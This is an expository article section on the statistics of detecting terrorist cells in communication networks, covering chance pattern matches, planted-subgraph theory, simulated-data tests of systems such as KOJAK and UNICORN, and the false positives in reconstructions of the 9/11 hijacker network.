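In a network of a million people with 20 links each on average, p is 0.00002. A star with four arms has five nodes, four links and 24 symmetries, because its arms can go in any of 24 orders. The expected number of stars is 1,000,000^5 × 0.00002^4 / 24, or about 6.7 billion.

| Pattern | Nodes (k) | Links (m) | Symmetries (s) | Expected chance matches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
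| Go-between | 3 | 2 | 2 | 200 million |
| Four-armed star | 5 | 4 | 24 | 6.7 billion |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1,333 |
| Four people all linked to each other | 4 | 6 | 24 | 0.000003 |

These patterns differ mostly because of how many links they have relative to nodes. If the population N grows but people still have 20 links each, the expected count of a pattern with k nodes and m links is proportional to N^(k − m). With ten times as many people, there would be ten times as many stars, the same number of triangles, and a hundredth as many fully linked groups of four. Searching a larger population therefore produces more chance matches for loose patterns, which have fewer links than nodes, and fewer for tight ones. A careful cell whose members avoid contacting each other will look like one of the loose patterns.

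The 6.7 billion stars are centred on at most a million people, because one person can be at the centre of many stars. Someone with exactly 20 contacts is at the centre of 4,845, and LAW can group these into a single match if the analyst asks for "four or more" contacts. For a pattern in which members of a group phone a central member, this kind of grouping cut the search from over 1,700 seconds to less than three. But it doesn't help to identify anyone here, because all but about three of the million people have at least four contacts.

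A more specific description of the people does help. Suppose each of the five people in the star must have a trait that 1 per cent of the population has, and that the trait is unrelated to who knows whom. The expected number of stars that match by chance falls by a factor of ten billion (100^5), to about 0.7. If one real cell also fits the pattern, the analyst will get 1.7 matches on average, one of them real. This is far better than the precision of less than 1 per cent that a good detector of individuals achieved at realistic base rates.

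These numbers are for exact matches only. The next table shows what happens when the analyst accepts stars in which some people lack the trait, or groups of four in which some links are missing.

| Departures allowed | Chance matches for the star with traits | Chance matches for the group of four | Chance of finding a real group of four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.7 | 0.000003 | 12% |
| Up to one | 330 | 0.8 | 42% |
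| Up to two | 66,000 | 100,000 | 74% |

For the group of four, allowing one missing link is worthwhile because it more than triples the recall and adds, on average, less than one innocent group. Allowing a second missing link less than doubles the recall and returns 100,000 other groups along with the real one. For the star with traits, allowing even one missing trait produces hundreds of innocent matches.

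### Why real graphs are worse

The random graph is too kind to the analyst in at least three ways.

In real networks, some people have many more links than others. If Carl's pizzeria has 1,000 customers who phone in their orders, it is at the centre of 41 billion four-armed stars, about six times as many as the formula gives for the whole population. An orchestrator that hands out tasks to four other AI agents also forms a star, by design.

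Real graphs are also clustered, meaning that two people who both know a third are likely to know each other. Suppose the million people live in households of five and everyone phones the other members of their household. These calls account for only four of each person's 20 links, but they create 2 million triangles and a million groups of four who are all linked to each other. The formula gave 1,333 triangles and practically no groups of four. The groups of four that would be most suspicious in a random graph are therefore extremely common in a real one, and nearly all of them are members of the same household.

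Finally, linked people often share traits. Suppose the trait is speaking Pashto, which 10,000 of the million people do, and half of a Pashto speaker's links are to other Pashto speakers. Then there will be about 4 million stars made up entirely of Pashto speakers, instead of 0.7. Even if only two of each speaker's 20 links are to other Pashto speakers, there will be nearly 7,000. Different traits can also have a common cause, as when a farmer buys fertiliser and rents a van.

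Simek and colleagues' main demonstration has this problem. They planted a scenario in their graph in which a scientist who has published research on pathogens is in contact online with a radicalised person, or follows that person's account, and both travel to the same virology conference. The search narrowed tens of thousands of people to three, which would save an analyst a lot of reading. But people who publish on pathogens are the people who go to virology conferences, and some of them may follow extremists because they study bioterrorism. Because the developers planted the scenario, the demonstration is better evidence that the search can find a known plot than that it avoids flagging innocent scientists.

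Analysts can use a more realistic comparison than the formula. *Fast Analytical Methods for Finding Significant Labeled Graph Motifs* describes the usual procedure, which is to generate many random graphs with about as many nodes and links as the real one, and with the links spread among the nodes in a similar way. The analyst counts how often the pattern occurs in each and works out how unusual the count in the real graph is. This corrects for the pizzeria, since the random graphs also contain nodes with 1,000 links, but not for households, because randomising the links breaks them up. The real graph will therefore have significantly more triangles than the random ones just because people who live together are linked to one another.

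Testing many patterns adds another source of error. Six nodes can be connected in more than 1.5 million different patterns if the links have a direction. An analyst who tested all of them, and counted any result with less than a 1 per cent probability of arising by chance as a discovery, could expect about 15,000 false discoveries even if the links were random.

### Measuring the risk for a particular pattern

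An agency can estimate how likely a search is to return a false positive for the pattern and data it plans to use, instead of relying on a general formula. In *Empirical Determination of Pattern Match Confidence in Labeled Graphs*, Migliori, Grady and Law (2014), working at a US Navy research centre, developed a method that makes this estimate from the pattern, the graph and the ontology that supplies the labels. They compared this likelihood to the signal-to-noise ratio of an ordinary sensor, and tested the method on artificial data and on data sets with known ground truth.

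They found power-law behaviour in several types of graph, which let them estimate how large a graph can get before an analyst should expect false positives. The formula for random graphs gives one such limit of 1.5 million people, the population at which the expected number of stars whose members all have the 1 per cent trait reaches one. That number is proportional to the population, so in a country of 300 million it would be 200.

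Migliori and colleagues described their method as one of the first to attach a measure of confidence to complex patterns in large data sets. They did so ten years after the report on LAW, so developers seem to have ranked matches by resemblance long before they had a good way to estimate how many were accidental. In *Computing quality scores and uncertainty for approximate pattern matching* (2015), Stracuzzi, Brost and colleagues gave each match a score that accounts for uncertainty. They were working on a similar problem in graphs of geographical data, where even a careful query can return many unintended matches.

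Either kind of estimate requires data in which innocent people behave realistically. The agency could, for example, run the pattern on real records from a place where it has no reason to expect a cell, and treat every match as false. This would count the families and farmers, but it would miss innocent behaviour that is common only where the agency intends to search.

### When a hidden group can be told from chance at all

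Mathematicians have asked when any method could detect a hidden group in a random graph. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (Elimelech and Huleihel, 2025) gives a general answer for dense graphs, in which the probability of a link stays fixed as the graph grows. Besides the link probabilities and the size of the graph, only three properties of the hidden group matter: its number of links, the number of links its best-connected member has within the group, and the density (links divided by nodes) of its densest part. Each property has a matching test. A statistician can count all the links in the graph, look for the node with the most links, or search for a part that is denser than chance would produce.

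Only the last of these tests, density, has any chance of detecting a small cell. A million people with 20 links each have 10 million links in total, give or take about 3,000 by chance, and a cell of five adds at most ten. A leader with four extra contacts won't stand out either, because someone in the population will have about 45 contacts by chance. A cell shaped like a four-armed star has a density of 0.8, and such stars occur throughout the graph. But five people who are all linked to each other have a density of 2 and would be unmistakable in a random graph.

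A group can also hide by dropping some of its innocent contacts. *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models* (2025) covers graphs in which an adversary removes links outside the hidden group before the statistician sees the graph. If the group's density is well below the logarithm of the size of the graph, detection becomes impossible, even where it would have been possible without the adversary. For instance, a very large star can normally be detected because its centre has too many contacts. If the person at the centre stops phoning friends, their number of contacts looks ordinary again, and the star blends in with the many similar ones that occur in a random graph.

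Even a group dense enough to stand out may be impractical to find. The best-known example is the planted clique, a group whose members are all linked to each other, in a graph where half of all other pairs are linked. For a million nodes, the expected-count formula gives about 130 accidental groups of 33 and only 0.0004 of 34, so anyone who found a group of 40 could be sure it was not an accident. Kunisky and Mao (2026) explain in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that exhaustive search works for groups larger than about 2 log₂ n, where n is the number of nodes, but known methods that run in a reasonable time need a group whose size is comparable to √n. For a million nodes, these sizes are about 40 and 1,000.

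Kunisky and Mao reduced how large a hidden group must be for an algorithm to find it, but only by a constant factor. Very fast methods already worked down to about 0.61√n, or 610 nodes in a graph of a million, and one of the new methods works down to about 0.33√n, or 330 nodes, with somewhat more computing. Slower methods can find smaller groups, but there is still a wide range of sizes in which a hidden group would be obvious once found and nobody knows a practical way to find it. Most researchers in the field believe that no practical way exists.

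This result is less relevant to counterterrorism than it may seem, because it assumes that half of all pairs are linked, which would give each person half a million contacts. If each person has only 20 contacts, a computer can easily check which of them know each other and list every group of four people who all know one another. In real records, however, that list contains a million groups from ordinary households. More computing power won't distinguish the cell from the households, because they have the same structure.

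An analyst can also detect a group without being able to identify its members. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) gives a separate condition for identifying every member, again for dense graphs and based on density. Exhaustive search can identify all the members if a measure of the group's density is above the logarithm of the size of the graph, but no method can if it is below. For example, an unusually busy centre may reveal that a large star is present, but the centre's innocent contacts look just like the ones that belong to the star.

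These results assume that the statistician sees the whole graph. *Fundamental Limits of Query-Based Subgraph Detection* (2026) considers an observer who can check only a limited number of pairs, chosen in advance. It notes that earlier work on planted cliques found that restricted access makes detection harder. Such restrictions can also widen the gap between what can be detected in principle and what a computer can detect in a reasonable time. An agency with one phone company's records also sees only some of the pairs, but it can't choose which ones.

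## Tests of detection systems on simulated terrorist data

Testing a detector requires data in which the members of the hidden group are already known. Real intelligence files rarely meet this condition, and most researchers could not access them. In the early 2000s, the US government therefore funded tests on simulated data through two linked research programmes, DARPA's Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) and the Air Force's Evidence Assessment, Grouping, Linking, and Evaluation (EAGLE).

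The contractor Information Extraction and Transport (IET) built a performance evaluation laboratory for these tests. Schrag and Goldfedder (2006), in *Expressive Threat Detection Validation Framework*, gave several reasons for using synthetic data. The designers know the truth, so they can score every answer. They can also vary the difficulty, for example by hiding more evidence or making innocent people behave more like terrorists. Because the people don't exist, the tests raise few privacy or secrecy problems.

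### How the laboratory worked

The laboratory's two main parts were a generator, which created the simulated world and its records, and a scorer, which compared a system's answers with the truth.

The generator creates threat groups and innocent groups, and both carry out projects. The innocent groups' projects are the clutter. Holder and Cook, who tested their own software on the simulated data, described the general plan of a project in *Graph-Based Structural Pattern Learning* (2006). A group forms, recruits people with the right abilities, acquires resources, visits a target and then exploits it. A threat group exploits the target by attacking it, while an innocent group puts it to some legitimate use. The designers gave the example of a farmer who buys fertiliser and fuel oil for his fields, and a bomber who buys the same things to destroy an office building.

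The systems under test receive only the records that projects leave, such as phone calls and emails. The generator leaves out some records and corrupts others. It also supplies an incomplete file on known threat groups and their members, like one an agency might already have. The systems also receive descriptions of most of the patterns the generator uses to create attacks. This makes the test considerably easier than real detection, because a real agency has no such description of the next attack.

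A system outputs structured guesses, such as a list of people who form a group. *Performance Evaluation for Automated Threat Detection* describes how the scorer extends precision and recall to guesses that are only partly right. Suppose the truth about an attack consists of a target, a group and a date. A system that names the right target and the wrong group but gives no date has a recall of one third, because it found one of three facts, and a precision of one half, because one of its two statements is correct. Its F-value, or F-measure, is 0.4.

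The scorer doesn't calculate a false-positive rate for groups. A system could propose almost any set of people, so there is no fixed number of innocent groups to divide by. Omitting the rate is reasonable, but it means that readers can't use a published score for finding groups to work out the precision at a different base rate.

IET planned to make the problem harder over the years by adding innocent people and innocent activity:

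| | Year 1 | Year 2.5 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Recorded transactions | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Threat events per clutter event | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.00008 |
| Threat individuals per innocent individual | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| Average members of a threat group | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The simulated data had eight attacks for every 100 innocent projects that resembled them in Year 1, and was planned to have eight for every 100,000 by Year 4. The number of terrorists stays between 700 and 800 after Year 2.5, while the population around them grows a hundredfold.

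Even the Year 4 settings make detection easier. About one person in 1,250 is a terrorist, eight times the rate that Jensen and colleagues considered extremely high for the US population, and a group of 80 people leaves far more traces than a cell of five. In Year 1, more than a quarter of the population were terrorists.

### Finding the rest of a known group

The University of Southern California built KOJAK, one of the most successful systems in these programmes. *The KOJAK Group Finder* (Adibi, Chalupsky and colleagues, 2004) describes in detail the system's Group Finder, which works in four phases.

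The system first applies about 50 logical rules to the file on known groups to infer further members. Under one rule, anyone else who deliberately took part in a known group's attack must also be a member. This rule is safe in the simulated world, where every participant in an attack belongs to a threat group and the records can state that someone took part deliberately. In a real case, investigators are often still trying to find out whether someone took part deliberately. The members from this phase are the seeds.

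The second phase is contact chaining with a filter. The system collects everyone who shared an activity with a seed, drops those with only weak connections, and repeats the process one hop further out.

In the third phase, the system ranks these people by mutual information, which measures how much knowing about one person's activity reveals about another's. For two people X and Y, it is

MI(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))],

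where the sum runs over all combinations of what the two might be doing, such as making a phone call, attending a meeting or neither.

The pizzeria example shows why mutual information is better than counting contacts. Suppose the records contain 100 calls. Adam is on 16 of them, eight with Bella and eight with Carl, who runs the pizzeria. Bella is on ten calls altogether, and Carl is on 50. The chance that Bella is on a randomly chosen call is 10 per cent, but it rises to 50 per cent if Adam is on the call. For Carl, the chance is 50 per cent either way. The mutual information is therefore 0.17 bits for Adam and Bella and zero for Adam and Carl, even though Adam spoke to them equally often.

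Mutual information deals well with busy shops and switchboards, but Adam's mother might also speak to few people other than Adam, and she would then rank as high as Bella. The measure picks out people with an unusually selective relationship to a suspect, and most such relationships are innocent.

The last phase cuts the ranked list at a threshold. Adibi and colleagues found that a real group was usually only 11 to 14 per cent as large as the list after expansion, so at least 86 per cent of the people on the list were not members. They chose thresholds by studying 13 types of data set in which the real members were known. When precision and recall mattered equally, they kept the top 8 per cent of the list for ordinary data but only the top 3 per cent when there was both more clutter and less evidence. Their thresholds gave an F-measure only about 6 per cent below the best achievable. An agency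 could not tune thresholds this way on its own data, because it would not know who the real members were.

Adibi and colleagues reported these average results for four data sets with between 11 and 19 groups each. The last column is a rough calculation from their averages that assumes the system keeps everyone it found by logic.

| Data | Precision | Recall | Recall from logic alone | Precision among people added after the logic phase |
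|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 62% |
| High clutter | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 36% |
| Low observability | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 39% |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 64% |

For a group of 100 people in the plain data, the system would find 87 members and wrongly list about 20 others. With high clutter, it would find 86 members and wrongly list about 60 others. Some of the people wrongly listed might belong to a different threat group rather than being innocent. Precision is high in the last row even though that data is the hardest, probably because of a stricter threshold, which would also explain why recall is lowest there.

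These results cover only known groups, where the system starts with some of the members. The logic phase finds about half of each group without error, which raises the precision of the whole list. An investigator mostly wants the names that the statistics add, and with high clutter only about a third of those are right. "High clutter" was also mild compared with the later plans. The lowest signal-to-clutter ratio Adibi and colleagues listed was 0.3, or about three innocent lookalikes for every threat.

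The Group Finder can also look for unknown groups, using as seeds any team that took part in an attack for which no known group was responsible. This still requires that an attack has happened and that the records name some of the attackers. Adibi and colleagues wrote that the system was best suited to problems where some of the group was already known.

### Scores as terrorists became rarer

Chalupsky (2006), in *KOJAK*, reported that the Group Finder came first in each of three programme-wide evaluations. Its F-value was 0.505 in Year 2, with 10,000 entities and 100,000 links, and 0.680 in Year 2.5, with data of the same size. In Year 3, the data became ten times larger, the planned ratio of threats to clutter fell to a tenth of its earlier level, and the F-value dropped to 0.498.

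An F-value of 0.498 could mean that half of the people the system listed were not members and half of the real members were missing. This is much worse than the results for known groups, probably in part because the systems in these evaluations had to list the members of every threat group, known or not. The drop between Year 2.5 and Year 3 is the best evidence from these programmes of how performance changes as threats become rarer. But it is only one comparison, and the size of the data and the amount of clutter both changed, so their effects can't be separated. The system may also have improved in the meantime, in which case the harder data had a larger effect than the scores suggest.

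There is no similar result for Year 4. Schrag and Goldfedder produced 41 data sets under the Year 4 plan, some with the full million people, and the largest ones took about four hours to generate. They listed the software, its documentation and the data as results, but no detection scores.

Other factors may have caused more difficulty than clutter. IET developed a method for finding which settings most affected a system, and applied it to a group detector that had processed 21 data sets. How the groups were connected had the clearest effect, and a pattern that strong had only a 0.06 per cent probability of occurring by chance. In the data sets where this setting made the problem harder, the number of recorded two-way communications per person mattered most.

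Holder and Cook's software, SUBDUE, was instead given examples of attacks and of innocent projects, and had to learn a pattern that distinguished them. In 2003, with an average of 93 attacks and 126 innocent projects, it was right 63 per cent of the time. In 2004, with 28 attacks and 280 innocent projects, its accuracy rose to 80 per cent. Holder and Cook attributed the improvement to the larger amount of data and described the performance as good overall.

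But a program that called every project innocent would have been right 91 per cent of the time on the 2004 data. If SUBDUE's 80 per cent accuracy applies to all 308 projects, it made about 62 mistakes. At most 28 of these were missed attacks, so at least 34 were false alarms. Its precision was at most 31 per cent, even if it caught every attack. It did better at telling threat groups from innocent groups, with an accuracy of 85 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "innocent".

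### When some of the known terrorists are innocent

Two researchers at New York University tested what happens when the starting information is wrong. They used 11 data sets of about 1,000 to 17,000 people each, generated by a simulator built for a Defense Department programme.

Their system averages contacts' scores, as in the example that starts from Adam, but gives more weight to contacts who interact often. People whom the file lists as terrorists keep a score of 1, and everyone else starts at 0.01. The system repeats the averaging 100 times, and the scores change a little less each time. It then requests more records about the 50 most suspicious people it has not yet requested records about, recalculates everyone's score, and continues until it has requested records about everybody or reached its 25th round of requests.

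The file was accurate for some data sets and badly wrong for others. The researchers counted how many of the 100 most suspicious people really were malicious, before the system requested any records and at the end:

| Share of listed terrorists who were innocent | Data sets | Malicious people in the top 100 at the start | Malicious people in the top 100 at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3 | 59 to 100 | 100 in each |
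| 6 to 27% | 4 | 21 to 93 | 34 to 99 |
| 65 to 77% | 4 | 21 to 32 | 1 to 18 |

The system did extremely well with an accurate file and could recover from a moderate number of errors. In one data set, more than a quarter of the listed terrorists were innocent, but the number of malicious people in the top 100 still rose from 21 to 99. When most of the listed terrorists were innocent, however, collecting more records made the results worse, because the system spread suspicion through innocent people's contacts and requested yet more records about them. Between 27 and 31 per cent of the people in these data sets were malicious, so choosing 100 people at random would have worked better.

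The other results also need comparing with the base rate, which ranged from 11 to 48 per cent. In one data set, 84 of the top 100 were malicious, in a population that was 47 per cent malicious. In another, the AUC was around 0.8, but only 34 of the top 100 were malicious, when a random choice of 100 would be expected to include 28.

The result on the data set with 99 correct names is the most impressive, because only 11 per cent of that population was malicious. If one person in 10,000 were malicious, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 7 per cent. This estimate is very uncertain because the false-positive rate is based on a single false alarm.

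The researchers also explained why the system could overcome errors in the file. In the simulated data, malicious people communicated as much as others but with far fewer people, so their links to each other were unusually strong. This could be true of a disciplined cell. But many real terrorists also have large families and busy jobs, which would make the method less able to correct errors in the file.

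They then gave every person a first score based on a simulated profile, similar to the first scores in Jensen and colleagues' model. Even when the profile separated malicious and innocent people almost perfectly, the first scores made no visible difference in eight of the 11 data sets, because the fixed scores of the listed people overwhelmed them. In this system, a mistaken entry in the file could therefore override nearly perfect evidence that a person's contacts were innocent.

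### A search without a seed

UNICORN, another part of KOJAK, doesn't need a list of known members. It looks for abnormal people, some of whom may be terrorists.

UNICORN first lists the types of path that occur in the graph. In a graph of scientific papers, one type is an author who writes a paper that cites another of the author's papers. For each person, UNICORN then calculates the share of all paths of each type that involve that person. These shares form the person's profile. UNICORN ranks people by how far their profile is from its nearest neighbours, the profiles most similar to it.

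Chalupsky (2010), in *Data Analytics Tools to Support Counter-Terrorism*, reported a test of the detection system UNICORN on a million simulated border crossings. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had generated the data, and about 20 threat individuals had been added by hand. In two hours, UNICORN listed the ten most abnormal names, and the top five were all threats. A name picked at random would have had about a one in 50,000 chance of being a threat, so luck can't explain the result.

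The first three of the five names were aliases of one man, and the other two belonged to two brothers, so UNICORN had found about three of the 20 threat individuals. It missed a planted group of travellers from Benin. Precision was 100 per cent for the first five names, but an analyst with real data would not know to stop there. Chalupsky identified no threats among the other five, so precision may have been only 50 per cent for the list of ten.

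The hand-made records may also have been easy to find because they were hand-made. A person who invents a terrorist's travels gives them a story, with false names and suspicious routes, while a computer generates everyone else's travels from general rules. UNICORN might have detected this difference. The records also included matches with a watch list, and if UNICORN used those matches, its search was not entirely without a seed.

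One successful test shows that the method can find some planted threats in a large data set. The test can't give a reliable false-positive rate, and it doesn't show how many innocent people would look abnormal in a million real border crossings. There could be a great many, such as diplomats, airline crews and people with two passports.

UNICORN's results on real data suggest the same problem. *KOJAK* describes a search of 12,755 authors of physics papers, in which Edward Witten was among the three most abnormal. He published less than many others in the data, but most people who cited him cited more than one of his papers. Witten has won the Fields Medal, so UNICORN had found somebody exceptional. When Chalupsky applied it to a simulated network of 400 phones, the 20 most abnormal were mostly phones with many connections. In a real city, many pizzerias would have phones like that.

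### Whether the innocent people were realistic

These precision measures all depend on how the simulated innocent people behave. Adding clutter to KOJAK's data reduced its precision from 0.81 to 0.59 with almost no change in recall, and the designers of the simulated data chose the amount and form of that clutter.

IET's world left out much of ordinary life. The designers knew that real people deal with separate circles of family, colleagues, neighbours and fellow worshippers, and have to travel between them. To generate large data sets quickly, they modelled every group activity with the same general plan, let people take part in any number of activities at once, and put everything in one place. These simplifications could have made the test too hard, because every innocent project resembled an attack in outline, or too easy, because there were no extended families who share a surname, a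 home town and a bank account. Without real data for comparison, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

The generator also simulated missing data unrealistically, by dropping records of each type at random with a fixed probability. Real agencies collect much more about people they already suspect, so a suspect's innocent friends appear in the files in great detail while other people's friends don't appear at all. This can make an ordinary circle of friends look like an unusually close group.

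Schrag and Goldfedder proposed a new laboratory that would fix some of these problems. Groups would gain and lose members over time, and the laboratory would also simulate how agencies collect intelligence. But they kept collection from affecting how the simulated people behaved, so a simulated terrorist who learned that the police were listening would not change phones. This allowed researchers to compare different systems on the same data, but it left out evasion.

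Simulated tests are useful for comparing systems and finding conditions in which a method fails, such as a file with many innocent suspects. But they can't establish how many innocent people a search of real records would flag, because the designers of the simulation would have to know how often innocent people do the things the detector treats as suspicious.

### The government's own assessment

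In 2006, ODNI officials wrote a guide for contractors who wanted to work on Tangram, a system for scoring suspects that was meant to build on this research. According to Government Executive, they wrote that with earlier methods they had been "very successful at detecting the entire group" when they knew one of its members. Without a known member, they wrote, "guilt-by-association fails", and they had no way to score a person whose associates were also unknown.

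*Total Information Lives Again* (Waterman, 2006) quoted another passage, which credited the successes to "highly accurate and analyst-vetted knowledge" about known terrorists. This fits the simulated results well. KOJAK performed best when it started with reliable members, and the New York system failed when most of its listed terrorists were innocent. But the quoted passages contain no figures, so they don't show whether the successes came from real cases or how many innocent people the methods flagged. The officials were also asking for help with a new project, so they had reasons both to praise the earlier work and to point out what remained to be done.

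The officials also mentioned research into how prone these methods were to "runaway false detections", which can start when a system treats a suspect's everyday contacts as accomplices. They considered this a known risk, but the published passages include nothing about how often it had happened.

Other methods were less advanced. Scoring a whole population at once was "still a promise rather than a reality" for real intelligence work. Some questions took days or weeks to answer, but officials wanted answers in hours or minutes.

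Tangram had not yet provided any evidence. Government Executive had reported that the system was being tested, partly on real intelligence data. ODNI (2006) replied in a letter to the National Journal, which first published the story, that the work was at a very early stage and that "no testing has actually occurred". ODNI also disputed the reported budget of $49 million and denied that the system would have access to people's private communications and financial records.

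The guide also acknowledged that it was hard to tell how much of any behaviour was normal, and that existing methods wrongly assumed people's behaviour stays constant. Robert Popp, a former deputy director of Total Information Awareness, told Government Executive that his researchers had discussed several times how to describe the behaviour of non-terrorists. They gave up because it was too hard, and proposed looking for specific signs of an attack instead, such as people paying cash for airline tickets at the last minute.

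## Reconstructions of known terrorist networks

Once the police have exposed a terrorist group, researchers can reconstruct its members' behaviour from court files, police records and newspapers instead of inventing it, but they still learn very little about people outside the group.

### Three difficulties with the records

*The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence* (Sparrow, 1991) assessed what police could gain from network analysis, which they hardly used at the time. Besides the size of the databases, Sparrow saw three main difficulties. The records are incomplete, and the gaps are "anything but random", because investigators mostly record what they have decided to look for. The boundaries of a group are unclear, since crime families overlap and some criminals are important precisely because they work with several groups. Relationships also change, so a link active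 in spring may be inactive by autumn, but most methods treat it as either present or absent.

Police methods could make the gaps worse. Analysts counted each person's known associates, a measure called degree, and put whoever had the most in the middle of a chart. Sparrow noted that this tends to pick out the person the police know most about. If they then watch that person more closely, they will find more associates, and the person will look even more important.

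For finding a network's weak points, he preferred measures such as betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other people pass through a given person. (If two paths tie, each counts as half.) But betweenness also depends on whose records the police hold. This table gives everyone's betweenness in the pizzeria example for three sets of records, ignoring who rang whom:

| | Everyone's calls | Only Adam's and Bella's calls | Only calls between members |
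|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adam | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bella | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Carl | 3.5 | 0 | – |
| Dina | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | – | – |

Carl, who just sells pizza, is the most central person in the complete records. If the police have only Adam's and Bella's phone bills, Adam and Bella rank highest and Carl scores 0. A researcher who reconstructs the cell after a trial would include only its members, and would correctly find that Bella holds the group together. But in the complete records, Bella scores lower than anyone except Emil. An analyst who had learned from the reconstruction to look for central people would find Carl first.

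Sparrow also suggested finding aliases by looking for two names that have many contacts in common but no direct link, a pattern he thought was very unlikely unless both names belonged to one person. However, two strangers who live on the same street and use the same shops, school and dentist would also fit this pattern.

### Krebs's map of the hijackers

Krebs (2002), in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, encountered all three difficulties when he charted the 11 September hijackers. He was a consultant who normally mapped working relationships inside companies, and he took his data from newspapers. For about a month, he added a new person or relationship almost every day. Some reports were wrong, including stories about a cell in Detroit that proved false within a week.

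He gave each link one of three strengths, based mainly on how much time the two people had spent together. People who had lived together or attended the same school or training got the strongest links. Those who had travelled together or gone to the same meetings got medium links, and those with only a financial transaction or an occasional meeting got the weakest.

Krebs began with the hijackers' long-standing, trusted ties and found them in 27 of the 171 possible pairs among the 19 men, or 16 per cent. (He counted each tie once in each direction, so he reports 54 of 342.) Many men on the same flight were more than two steps apart, which limited how many others a captured hijacker could give away. The group had 1.4 links per person, fewer than the two per person in a family of five who all phone each other.

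Krebs then added six temporary links from documented meetings, including one in Las Vegas. He reported that these cut the average distance between hijackers by over 40 per cent, from 4.75 steps to 2.79. The first average seems to be a mistake, since only two of the 19 men in his table have a figure above 4.75. The individual figures average about 3.5 steps without the meetings and 2.6 with them, a fall of about a quarter. That is still a large effect for six links. Krebs thought that a covert network might be easiest to discover during such bursts of activity.

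There was much less to detect between meetings, because the hijackers rarely used their strong ties while in America. Those ties came from school, family and training camps in Afghanistan. This is a problem for any method that measures how often people are in contact, such as the New York University system, because the hijackers' closest relationships might have looked weak in phone records.

Krebs also wrote that the hijackers had almost no ties to outsiders, which would make them easier to separate from everyone else. But his data came from newspapers and were unlikely to include such ties even if they existed, because reporters were looking for accomplices and had little reason to mention everyday contacts such as shopkeepers.

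He was cautious about using the method to prevent attacks. Investigators used network analysis more for prosecution, where they already have a suspect and can collect that person's bank, phone and travel records. He suggested that agencies trying to find a group before it acts should pool their information to identify possible suspects, then map each suspect's contacts and look for overlaps. He wrote that a link to a terrorist does not prove guilt but does invite investigation.

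### Innocent people with the same contacts

An investigation would naturally have started with Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, whose travels in Southeast Asia intelligence agencies had detected in 2000, according to Lawfare. Connor's *Run the program, join the dots and find the terrorist* describes how Krebs built up the network from two nodes. Starting from these two men, Krebs found that all 19 hijackers were within two steps. That result depends on which ties are counted, because the distances in his map of the 19 imply that some were at least three steps from both men, even with the temporary links included.

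If we accept the result, a two-step search would have had a recall of 100 per cent. But the map, like Jonas and Harper's list of links between the hijackers, leaves out nearly all the innocent people within reach, so we can't calculate the precision or the false-positive rate from it. If each of the two men had 20 contacts, and each contact had 20 more, the search would cover up to 840 people, and the other 17 hijackers would be about 2 per cent of them. If everyone had 100 contacts, it would cover up to 20,200 people, with a precision below 0.1 per cent. A single bank or flying school among the contacts could add thousands more people.

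The *Social Network Analysis Primer* (2021), British police guidance from the West Midlands police and crime commissioner, recommends requiring additional evidence of an actual association when someone is two steps from a suspect.

A map built around known terrorists can include innocent people. In a passage about the hijackers' accomplices, Krebs presents a map that adds 18 of the hijackers' direct contacts, including Lotfi Raissi, an Algerian pilot who lived in Britain. Raissi ranks above al-Mihdhar on this map by degree, betweenness and closeness (how few steps a person is from everyone else). In April 2002, a British judge refused to extradite Raissi to the United States and said there was no evidence linking him to terrorism.

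Reconstructions may also omit some of the guilty. De Moor (2018), in *Forensic DNA databases as data sources for criminological research*, noted that police and court records cover only detected or reported crimes, that police solve few of these, and that offenders who escape arrest may differ from those who don't. *Assessing the missing data problem in criminal network analysis* (2020) combined police data on known offenders with DNA data on unknown ones. The combined networks were larger and had a different structure. A detector trained on arrested offenders could therefore learn patterns specific to offenders who get caught.

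Most of this research reconstructs networks after an attack, but a US Army project called Able Danger tried to map al-Qaeda before the September 11 attacks. Government Executive's *Army project illustrates promise, shortcomings of data mining* describes how analysts collected web pages that mentioned al-Qaeda and combined them with classified intelligence. Erik Kleinsmith, who led the work, said that one such collection would bring in 16,000 people. The analysts looked for people who connected two known suspects, then examined those people's other contacts, and eventually picked out about 20 names for closer study.

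This was a large reduction, but there is no way to tell how many of the 20 were terrorists. Kleinsmith was ordered to stop in March 2000, and his team later destroyed the data because of Army rules on keeping information about Americans. Former members of the project said it had identified Mohamed Atta, the hijackers' leader. The Pentagon searched more than 80,000 documents and found no chart with his name.

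The same group of analysts had previously looked for leaks of military technology to China. Government Executive reported that the names that came up included Condoleezza Rice, then provost of Stanford University, and William Cohen, then Secretary of Defense. Cohen's deputy, John Hamre, said that such searches of raw information produced too many possible correlations to be useful.

The CIA had flagged al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, two of the men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon, so investigators didn't need a search like this to identify them. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Haunted by Years of Missed Warnings*, the FBI made only a routine attempt to find them in the weeks before the attacks.

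### How errors change who looks important

Adding people to a map can change who seems important. In *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks*, Krebs published a larger version of his map, with about 60 people instead of 37. Nawaf al-Hazmi had the highest betweenness on the smaller map, but on the larger one he is fourth and Atta is first. Essid Sami Ben Khemais, who wasn't on the smaller map, is second. Zacarias Moussaoui, who scored zero on the smaller map, is third.

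Krebs wrote that the scores on the smaller map did not necessarily confirm that Atta was the leader, but he thought the scores on the larger map supported it. By then he already knew Atta was the leader from the investigation and a video of Osama bin Laden. An analyst without that knowledge would have had to choose between the two rankings. Krebs warned in both papers that these measures are very sensitive to small changes in the data.

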